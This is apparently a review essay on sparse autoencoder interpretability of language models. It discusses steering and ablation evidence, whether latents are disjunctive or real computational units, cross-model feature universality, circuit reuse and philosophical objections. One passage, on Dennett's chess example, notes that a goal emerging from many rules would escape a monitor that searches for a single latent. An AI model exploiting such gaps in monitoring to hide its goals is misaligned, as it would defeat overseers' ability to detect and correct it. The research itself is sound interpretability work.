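Context-binding latents seem to track different things in different texts. In one text, a latent seemed to track facts about a casino, while its opposite tracked the search for a buyer. In another, the same two latents seemed to track healthcare and a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model with each latent and used a language model to judge which latent's activating examples the resulting text resembled. The answer was unclear in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same text, compared with 71% when they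 came from other texts.

The first latent could follow a single rule even if its label reads "casinos or healthcare", which looks like a disjunction. For example, it might mark whichever topic is currently active, just as "here" refers to London in one conversation and Paris in another. Sun and colleagues couldn't rule out that it instead represents some general property that is hard to describe.

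This defence covers only some dense latents. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of them and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparser features. The nullspace latents also complicate Zhang and Wang's benchmark, because they show that a latent can carry a lot of activation without much direct effect on the next token. Dense latents might also partly explain why dominant latents score low, since a label based on short passages will often miss position or the next letter. They can't easily explain all of it, because the gap remained when Zhang and Wang compared latents that fired about equally often.

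### Disjunctions in human vocabulary

A latent's label may contain "or" because human language has no word for the concept. Zhang and colleagues treat both concepts and latents as sets of inputs, so if a latent fires on tigers and cars, the set of all inputs that activate it is itself a concept by this definition. The latent is then polysemantic only relative to human vocabulary. They cite Hewitt and colleagues (2025), who argue that machines have concepts we cannot name, and Cammarata (2026), who argues that neurons that seem polysemantic often detect a single coherent pattern.

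Some latents may each have a single unfamiliar concept, but defining concepts as sets can't tell us which ones do. Any set of inputs would count as a concept, even one chosen at random, just as any class of things is a property for Lewis. To show that a latent has one unfamiliar concept, a researcher needs to propose a pattern and check it on new inputs. Someone who thinks the tiger and car latent detects bold stripes can test it on zebras and plain cars. If a latent detects "coff", it should fire on "coffer" but not on "espresso". If the pattern predicts new cases better than the list of topics does, the disjunction was only in the label. If the list keeps predicting better, the latent is probably disjunctive, although someone may find a better pattern later.

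Absorption is harder to explain as a gap in our vocabulary. We could invent a word for "starts with S but is not 'short'", but the spelling experiment suggests that the model doesn't use that category, since it relied on the same S direction for "short". The sparsity penalty caused the feature to exclude "short".

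## Whether networks use features as units, and in how many forms

Inputs that look unrelated to a reader could still function as one category in a network if its later layers respond to all of them in the same way. To find out, researchers have to change a latent's activation and see how the model's output changes, because reading the passages that activate the latent isn't enough.

### What steering and ablation have shown

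Steering sets a latent's activation to a value that the input would not have produced, while ablation sets it to zero. In both cases, changing the activation of latent $i$ by $\delta$ changes the activation vector by $\delta d_i$, where $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction.

Bricken and colleagues used both methods in 2023 on a latent for Arabic script, which Arabic, Farsi and Urdu share. This script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. When they ablated the latent in one example, their small model became worse at predicting Arabic characters and better at predicting a full stop. The latent also helped with Arabic script when it was about half as active, though the effect was smaller. This is useful evidence because a second, unrelated group of inputs would most likely be found among the weaker activations.

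Bricken and colleagues regard such effects as a check on the autoencoder, which is not trained on the model's output. A latent that only described a pattern in the text, unconnected to the model's computation, should not have such a selective effect. But they chose latents that were easy to analyse, in a single-layer model, where a latent's effect on the output is nearly linear.

About eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, steered Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model. One of their latents responds to errors in code. It fires on misspelled variable names, division by zero and invalid inputs to functions, in several programming languages, but it did not fire on misspelled words in ordinary English. As a list, these inputs look rather disjunctive. Steering suggests that they have something in common:

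- When the researchers turned the latent up on correct code, the model invented an error message.
- When they gave it a large negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output that the code would have produced without the bug.
- When they did the same after adding a marker for a new line of code, the model rewrote the code correctly, although this depended on the details of the prompt.

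Another latent fires on the names of functions that add numbers, including functions that only call another function to do the adding. Turning it on in code that did no addition made the model behave as if it had been asked to add.

These experiments show what each direction does when a researcher inserts it, but not whether the model treats a misspelled variable and a division by zero alike. A researcher could test this by ablating the latent separately on each type of error. If the model then failed to detect divisions by zero but still detected misspellings, the latent would resemble Kim's jade, because evidence about one type of error would not support conclusions about the other.

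Later steering experiments have had messier results. When Mueller and colleagues steered a latent for one concept, the combined effect on other concepts was typically larger than the intended effect. Anthropic's latent for unsafe code could make risky behaviour more or less likely, depending on the setting and how far the researchers turned it up.

### Why a successful intervention is not enough

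Suppose a model has separate features for doctors and hospitals, and a later neuron promotes the word "ward" when the hospital feature exceeds 2, regardless of the doctor feature. Now suppose the autoencoder has learned a doctor latent that also contains some of the hospital direction, as in the feature hedging experiment. For each unit of "doctor", the latent adds 0.3 of "hospital".

If a researcher steers this latent to 10, it adds about 3 units of "hospital", and the model starts writing about wards. At an ordinary activation of 1, the latent adds only about 0.3 units, so on its own it has no effect on the neuron. The researcher would be wrong to conclude from the steering result that the model uses its doctor feature to predict "ward". Steering at extreme strength, as in the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, can produce effects that the latent never has in normal use.

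Ablation avoids extreme values, but it also weakens everything that overlaps with the latent's direction. If a latent combines ten directions that the network uses separately, removing it will damage all ten. Ablation can also miss a unit that the network uses, if other latents carry the same information. For example, several latents in Bricken and colleagues' model help represent Arabic script. The main one did not activate on some instances of "al-", the Arabic for "the", and another activated on exactly those instances.

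A successful intervention shows that a direction contains something the network responds to. Testing whether the network uses the direction as a unit requires changing the direction's parts separately and observing the effects.

### The giraffe objection

A network might work with the attributes of animals while an autoencoder reports one latent for each animal. Suppose that a layer has fifty perpendicular directions for attributes such as size, diet and neck length, and that each animal has 25 of these attributes at a strength of 0.2. The activation vector for "giraffe" then has length one, and two different dictionaries can reconstruct it exactly:

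| Dictionary | Latents for 1,000 animals | Latents active on "giraffe" | Total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per attribute | 50 | 25 | 5 |
| One latent per animal | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |

If the autoencoder has enough latents, the sparsity penalty favours one latent per animal. The giraffe latent would fire only on giraffes and have an accurate label. Steering with it would make the model write about giraffes, because its direction contains all 25 attributes. Ablating it would remove those attributes. The latent would pass all these tests even if the later layers used only the attributes and did not use "giraffe" as a unit.

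The network's real units could even look disjunctive in this dictionary, because, as with grue, whether something looks disjunctive depends on the vocabulary used to describe it. For example, a later neuron that responds to long necks reads a single attribute direction, but a researcher describing it with animal latents would need a list such as "giraffe or llama or ostrich".

Changing one attribute at a time could distinguish the two cases. A researcher might add the direction for long necks to the activation vector for "horse". If the model then gave "treetops" as the place where horses eat, but still answered other questions about horses correctly, this would suggest that it computes with the attributes. Researchers could also test the model on an animal too rare to have its own latent. If the model computes with attributes, it should still be able to reason about that animal.

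Templeton and colleagues report a result that fits this objection. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but in a dictionary of 34 million latents, they found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. They take this as a sign that the model contains many more features than they found. But they also point out that a model can specify a concept by combining other features. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together specify New York City. The model could therefore have features for the remaining boroughs that the autoencoder missed, or it could represent those boroughs only by combining other features.

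More common concepts are also more likely to have their own latents. In each of the three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. For the largest dictionary, which had about 12 million working latents, that frequency was somewhat below one mention in 12 million tokens. A latent for giraffes might therefore appear simply because the dictionary was large enough to include one.

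Despite this objection, some animal latents may be real units. Facts such as the spelling of "giraffe" can't be worked out from size and neck length, so the network may need something specific to giraffes as well as the shared attributes. But the latent would appear, and steering with it would work, whether or not the network has a giraffe-specific unit.

### Latents that are active at different layers

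A feature might also take several forms as it passes through a network. To follow features through a model, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single autoencoder on the activation vectors from every layer, so each latent had the same encoder vector and decoder direction throughout. Because the residual stream carries information from each layer to the next, they expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay on.

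For any one token, a latent often fired at only one layer, but this layer could differ between tokens. Lawson and colleagues measured this by the variance of the layers at which a latent fires. For example, if a latent fires only at layer 2 on one token and only at layer 8 on another, the variance is zero for each token but 9 for the two together. In the models they studied, the variance for a single token was roughly 1% to 10% of the latent's overall variance.

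One explanation is that the model keeps the same information but changes the direction that represents it, so different latents take over from layer to layer. That would be one unit in several forms. To test this explanation, Lawson and colleagues first translated each layer's vectors into something closer to the last layer's format. This only modestly increased the number of layers over which a latent was active on a single token. Either the translation was too crude or changing directions are not the whole explanation.

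Conversely, one latent could cover several units. A latent that fires at layer 2 and at layer 8 has the same direction in both places, but the layers that follow each may apply different weights to it.

A third possibility is that the autoencoder, a TopK design that usually allowed 32 latents to fire on each vector, causes the pattern. A latent can drop out because others outrank it, even if its direction is still present. Checking the pre-activation at the layers where a latent is inactive would help rule this out. Researchers could then compare the passages that activate the latent at each layer and the effects of ablating it there.

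### Features shared across languages

The Golden Gate Bridge latent is a clearer case of one unit with varied causes. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Russian, Greek and Vietnamese, after removing any English in brackets. On every version, this latent had a higher average activation than any other. Unlike with coffee and coffins, shared spelling can't explain this, because several of the languages use different scripts.

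But the languages, like the photographs of the bridge, only cause the latent to fire and are not different forms of it. The firing pattern doesn't show whether the model then uses the latent's direction in the same way in every language.

Grammar would be a harder test, because languages can express the same category in very different ways. English usually marks a plural with "-s", Arabic often changes the vowels inside the word, and Russian changes the ending according to the noun's role in the sentence. A latent that fired on plurals in all three languages would be responding to words with few surface patterns in common. If the model used it as a single unit, ablating it should make the model worse at choosing plural verb forms in each language, and a steering strength chosen on English sentences should also work in Russian. If ablation affected only English, the label "plural" would cover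 separate mechanisms.

### Features shared across models

Different models can also represent the same thing in different ways, so Bricken and colleagues compared two. They trained a second one-layer model on the same text, changing only its random starting weights, and trained an autoencoder on that model's activations. One of the new latents also responded to Arabic script, and its activation had a 0.91 correlation with that of the original Arabic-script latent. This is a stronger test than retraining the autoencoder alone, because the network itself is different. Bricken and colleagues think that such matches suggest features have some existence beyond individual models. But they take no position on whether models are fundamentally composed of features or features are just a convenient description.

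Whole groups of latents may also have similar arrangements in different models. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this as follows:

1. Run the same text through two models and pair each latent in one with the latent in the other whose activation correlates with it most strongly.
2. Remove pairs that respond mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no shared word among their top tokens, and cases where several latents have the same partner.
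3. Measure how similarly the two sets of decoder directions are arranged.
4. Compare the result with the score for random pairings.

They used two measures of similarity. The first finds linear combinations of coordinates that correlate across the two sets, so it allows for some stretching of one set relative to the other. The second correlates the distances between latents in one model with the corresponding distances in the other, much as Laakso and Cottrell did with activation vectors. For a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of the larger Gemma-2-9B, the first measure gave 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. The second gave only 0.195, though this was also far above chance.

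The models therefore seem to share an arrangement that linear maps can reveal, but not a detailed pattern of distances. The high score describes only the roughly 10% to 30% of pairs left after filtering, whose latents already responded to similar words, so it doesn't show that most latents have a counterpart.

Superposition can hide similarities between networks, as it did in the pairs of small networks that Longon and colleagues trained. Matching latents instead of neurons greatly increased the similarity score for networks with 16 or 32 neurons, but lowered it for networks with 8, possibly because those networks had learned fewer features in common. The pairs of larger networks are a clear example of one feature represented by different combinations of neurons.

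The evidence from trained image classifiers is less direct, because nobody knows their true features. Matching latents made two deep layers look more alike across training runs, but it made an intermediate layer of the classifier ResNet50 look less alike. Longon and colleagues also used linear regression to predict one network's latents from the other's, and this usually worked less well than the same test on neurons. They acknowledge that the autoencoders might construct new representations instead of recovering the networks' own.

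As with Kim's Martians, these differences between models are not evidence against a feature being a unit within one model. They do mean that a direction found in one model can't simply be copied into another. A researcher has to translate it first, and should then check that it has the same effect in the second model.

### Whether a task uses the same latents each time

Within a single model, researchers can ask whether different examples of a task depend on the same parts. A circuit is a small set of a network's parts that is responsible for a particular behaviour. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested how consistent circuits are across six tasks. The tasks included two-digit addition, science questions and completing sentences such as "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to", where the answer is "Frodo". They used this method:

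1. Take 1,000 examples of a task, each with an altered version that has a different answer.
2. For each example, estimate how much every part of the model contributes to the right answer, and keep the top 10%.
3. Define the task's circuit as the parts that appear in at least half of these lists.
4. Calculate reuse, the average share of each example's list that belongs to the task's circuit.
5. Ablate the circuit and compare the damage to its own task with the damage from ablating other tasks' circuits.

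They tried this with whole components (attention heads and feedforward blocks), with individual neurons, and, in Gemma-2-2B, with latents. The table's last column shows how much more accuracy a task lost when they ablated its own circuit than when they ablated another task's, as a share of the task's original accuracy.

| Parts of Gemma-2-2B | Reuse | Extra damage from its own circuit |
|---|---|---|
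| Components | 91% to 100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |
| Latents | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |

The components are consistent, but they are much the same for every task, so they don't reveal how the model does any particular task. The latents are more specific to their tasks but vary widely between examples. Feature splitting doesn't seem to explain this variation. On the three tasks with the highest reuse, Li and Subramani also tried dictionaries with about four times as many latents, and reuse stayed about the same or fell slightly.

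The sentences about names show one possible reason for low reuse. Ablating the 256 latents that most examples shared left the model's accuracy at 100%. But when Li and Subramani ablated each example's own top latents, the probability of the right name fell by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ from example to example.

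Low reuse doesn't make any of those latents disjunctive. We wouldn't expect a latent that helps select "Frodo" to be active in a sentence about Mary. The model might apply one operation, such as copying the name that occurs only once, to a different latent each time. The task would then have a single mechanism with different contents, and the unit would be the operation. Or the model might use several unrelated methods that all produce the right name. Low reuse is compatible with both, so researchers would need to compare how information moves through the model in different examples to tell them apart.

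Addition was more consistent, with 41% reuse, and ablating the shared latents removed all of the model's accuracy on it. This is better evidence that a task depends on a common set of latents. But the experiment could not test everything the model does, because Li and Subramani left in place whatever the autoencoders failed to reconstruct, which was 6% to 53% of the variance, depending on the layer.

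### Testing which latents carry task signal

Among thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any label by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses a statistical method called knockoffs to limit such false discoveries. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent's activations. It has the same correlations with the other latents as the original, but contains no information about the label beyond what the real latents provide.

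Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of 32,768 latents from a layer of Pythia-70M and ran 4,096 sentences from film reviews through the model, each labelled positive or negative. A simple classifier then predicted the labels from the 512 latents and their 512 knockoffs together. If $\beta_j$ is the weight that the classifier gives to latent $j$ and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ is the weight of its knockoff, the latent's score is

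$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|.$$

A latent that adds nothing is equally likely to score above or below zero. The number of large negative scores therefore gives an estimate of how many large positive ones are due to chance. The method selects every latent that scores at least $t$, where $t$ is the lowest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le 0.1.$$

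This selected 129 latents, or about 25%. If the method's assumptions hold, no more than about 10% of such selections should be false on average.

Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, but this doesn't follow. A latent for mathematical notation could be a good unit of the model and have no bearing on whether a reviewer liked a film. The test also measures whether a latent adds information beyond the other 511, so it can reject one of two latents that carry the same signal. Enkhbayar describes the latents with strongly negative scores as misleading, although some negative scores are expected by chance and the method uses them to set the threshold.

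The guarantee also depends on the knockoffs matching the distribution of the real activations. Enkhbayar generated them from a bell-shaped distribution, which is a poor fit for latents that are exactly zero on most inputs.

A selected latent may still respond to unrelated things. For example, a latent that fired on both praise for films and tax law would look like a clean signal of positive sentiment when tested on film reviews, because they rarely discuss tax law. The test also measures only association with labels that people wrote, without changing anything in the model, so it can help researchers choose which latents to ablate but can't show that the model uses them.

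### The strong feature hypothesis

Much early work on sparse autoencoders assumed what critics call the strong feature hypothesis. It holds that a network computes by manipulating features, that each feature is a direction in activation space, and that each has a single meaning that people can understand. Some of these claims can be true when others are false. A network might compute with directions that people can't interpret, or with understandable concepts that don't fit on a single direction, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle.

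One objection is that the hypothesis explains understanding by assuming it. If a model understands bridges by activating a bridge feature, something has to make that feature represent bridges. That can't be the feature's own understanding of bridges, which would require a further feature inside it. Its meaning must come at least partly from how the rest of the network produces and uses it. If so, researchers need to study what a feature does before they can be confident of what it represents.

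Defenders can drop the claim about meaning and keep the claim that directions are the units a network computes with. This version is easier to defend, but finding a useful mechanism that no list of directions describes well would still count against it. The circular representation of weekdays is already a problem if every feature must be one-dimensional. Defenders can allow features with more dimensions, but the hypothesis becomes harder to test each time they broaden the definition.

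Another objection is that a system can behave according to a rule that none of its parts represents. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the example of a chess program that, according to the designer of a rival program, thought it should get its queen out early. No part of the program encoded this aim, which emerged from many other rules working together. If a language model has a goal of this kind, a monitor that looks for a latent representing it will find none. The objection limits what features can explain, but some concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, could still have their own directions.

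### Whether latents are the parts that compute

Critics also doubt that latents are computational primitives, the basic parts of a network's calculations. Each neuron in a feedforward block applies a nonlinear step to its own input, but no component of the network corresponds to a latent. Li and Subramani note that latents are not necessarily natural to a model in the way that neurons are. Latents do not simply duplicate neurons, since for 82% of the latents that Templeton and colleagues sampled, no neuron in an earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent. We would expect this result if features were spread over many neurons, but also if the autoencoder had found patterns that the network does not use one at a time.

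Li and Subramani's experiment does not clearly favor either side. Circuits made of latents were about as specific as those made of neurons and slightly more consistent. They were also about a tenth of the size, averaging 226 latents compared with 2,242 neurons. But the method largely guaranteed this difference in size, because it kept the top 10% of all 239,616 neurons but only the top 10% of the 10,700 to 31,100 latents whose activation differed between an example and its altered version.

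A more powerful autoencoder would not necessarily settle the matter. Bricken and colleagues chose a simple encoder partly because they worried that a more thorough search could recover features that the network cannot read from its own activation vectors. That concern applies to methods such as ConSDL, which searches for the best combination of latents over many rounds. A feature that can be recovered and is stable across training runs may still be unavailable to the next layer.

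### Grindrod's holism

Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, asks whether latents are parts of meaning. Holism is the view that words get their meaning from their relations to other words. Language models seem to fit this view, because they place words with similar uses close together. Latents suggest an alternative, which Grindrod calls the feature composition view. On this view, the meaning of "king" might consist of features such as masculine, royal and leader.

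One argument for this view is that the active latents add up to the activation vector, so they must be its parts. Grindrod replies with an analogy. Suppose we print every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten strips. Many strips will be identical, and we can recombine them into many different words, but the strips are not units of meaning. Accurate reconstruction is therefore not enough to show that latents are units of meaning, although many latents have sensible labels, which is some evidence that they are.

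The analogy also applies to steering. Swapping one strip might turn "cat" into "car" and change what a reader thinks of, but this would not give the strip a meaning, because the same strip would have an unrelated effect in another word. The analogy would not apply to a latent that had the same effect in many different contexts, so one or two prompts are not enough to test a latent.

Grindrod also examines the latents that are active on "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. The four that made a noticeable contribution responded to forms of "grow", words ending in "-ing", words that predict "me" or "myself", and verbs about the body. The latent for "grow" supplies most of the meaning, so splitting the word into latents does little to explain what it means. A dictionary with tens of millions of latents also has far more latents than there are words, so nothing requires it to use a small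 set of basic meanings.

Fodor raised an older problem for such views. If "red" means "coloured" plus something else, the something else must already pick out red things, all of which are coloured, so the "coloured" part seems redundant. Latents add another difficulty because they vary in strength, and it is unclear what it would mean for "king" to be half as royal. Grindrod offers no solution to this problem.

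These arguments concern whether latents are parts of a word's meaning. A latent that isn't part of a word's meaning could still be a unit that the network uses. For example, a latent for "-ing" endings contributes little to the meaning of "growing", but it could have a consistent role in grammar. Holism is also compatible with such units, just as we can give each city its own coordinates even if we know the distances between cities.

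Grindrod concludes that the holistic picture still holds after the discovery of features, provided the features are countable. Feature manifolds make this condition harder to assess. An autoencoder can divide a circle of hues into 24 arcs or 240, so we could not determine how many features the network has by counting the autoencoder's latents.
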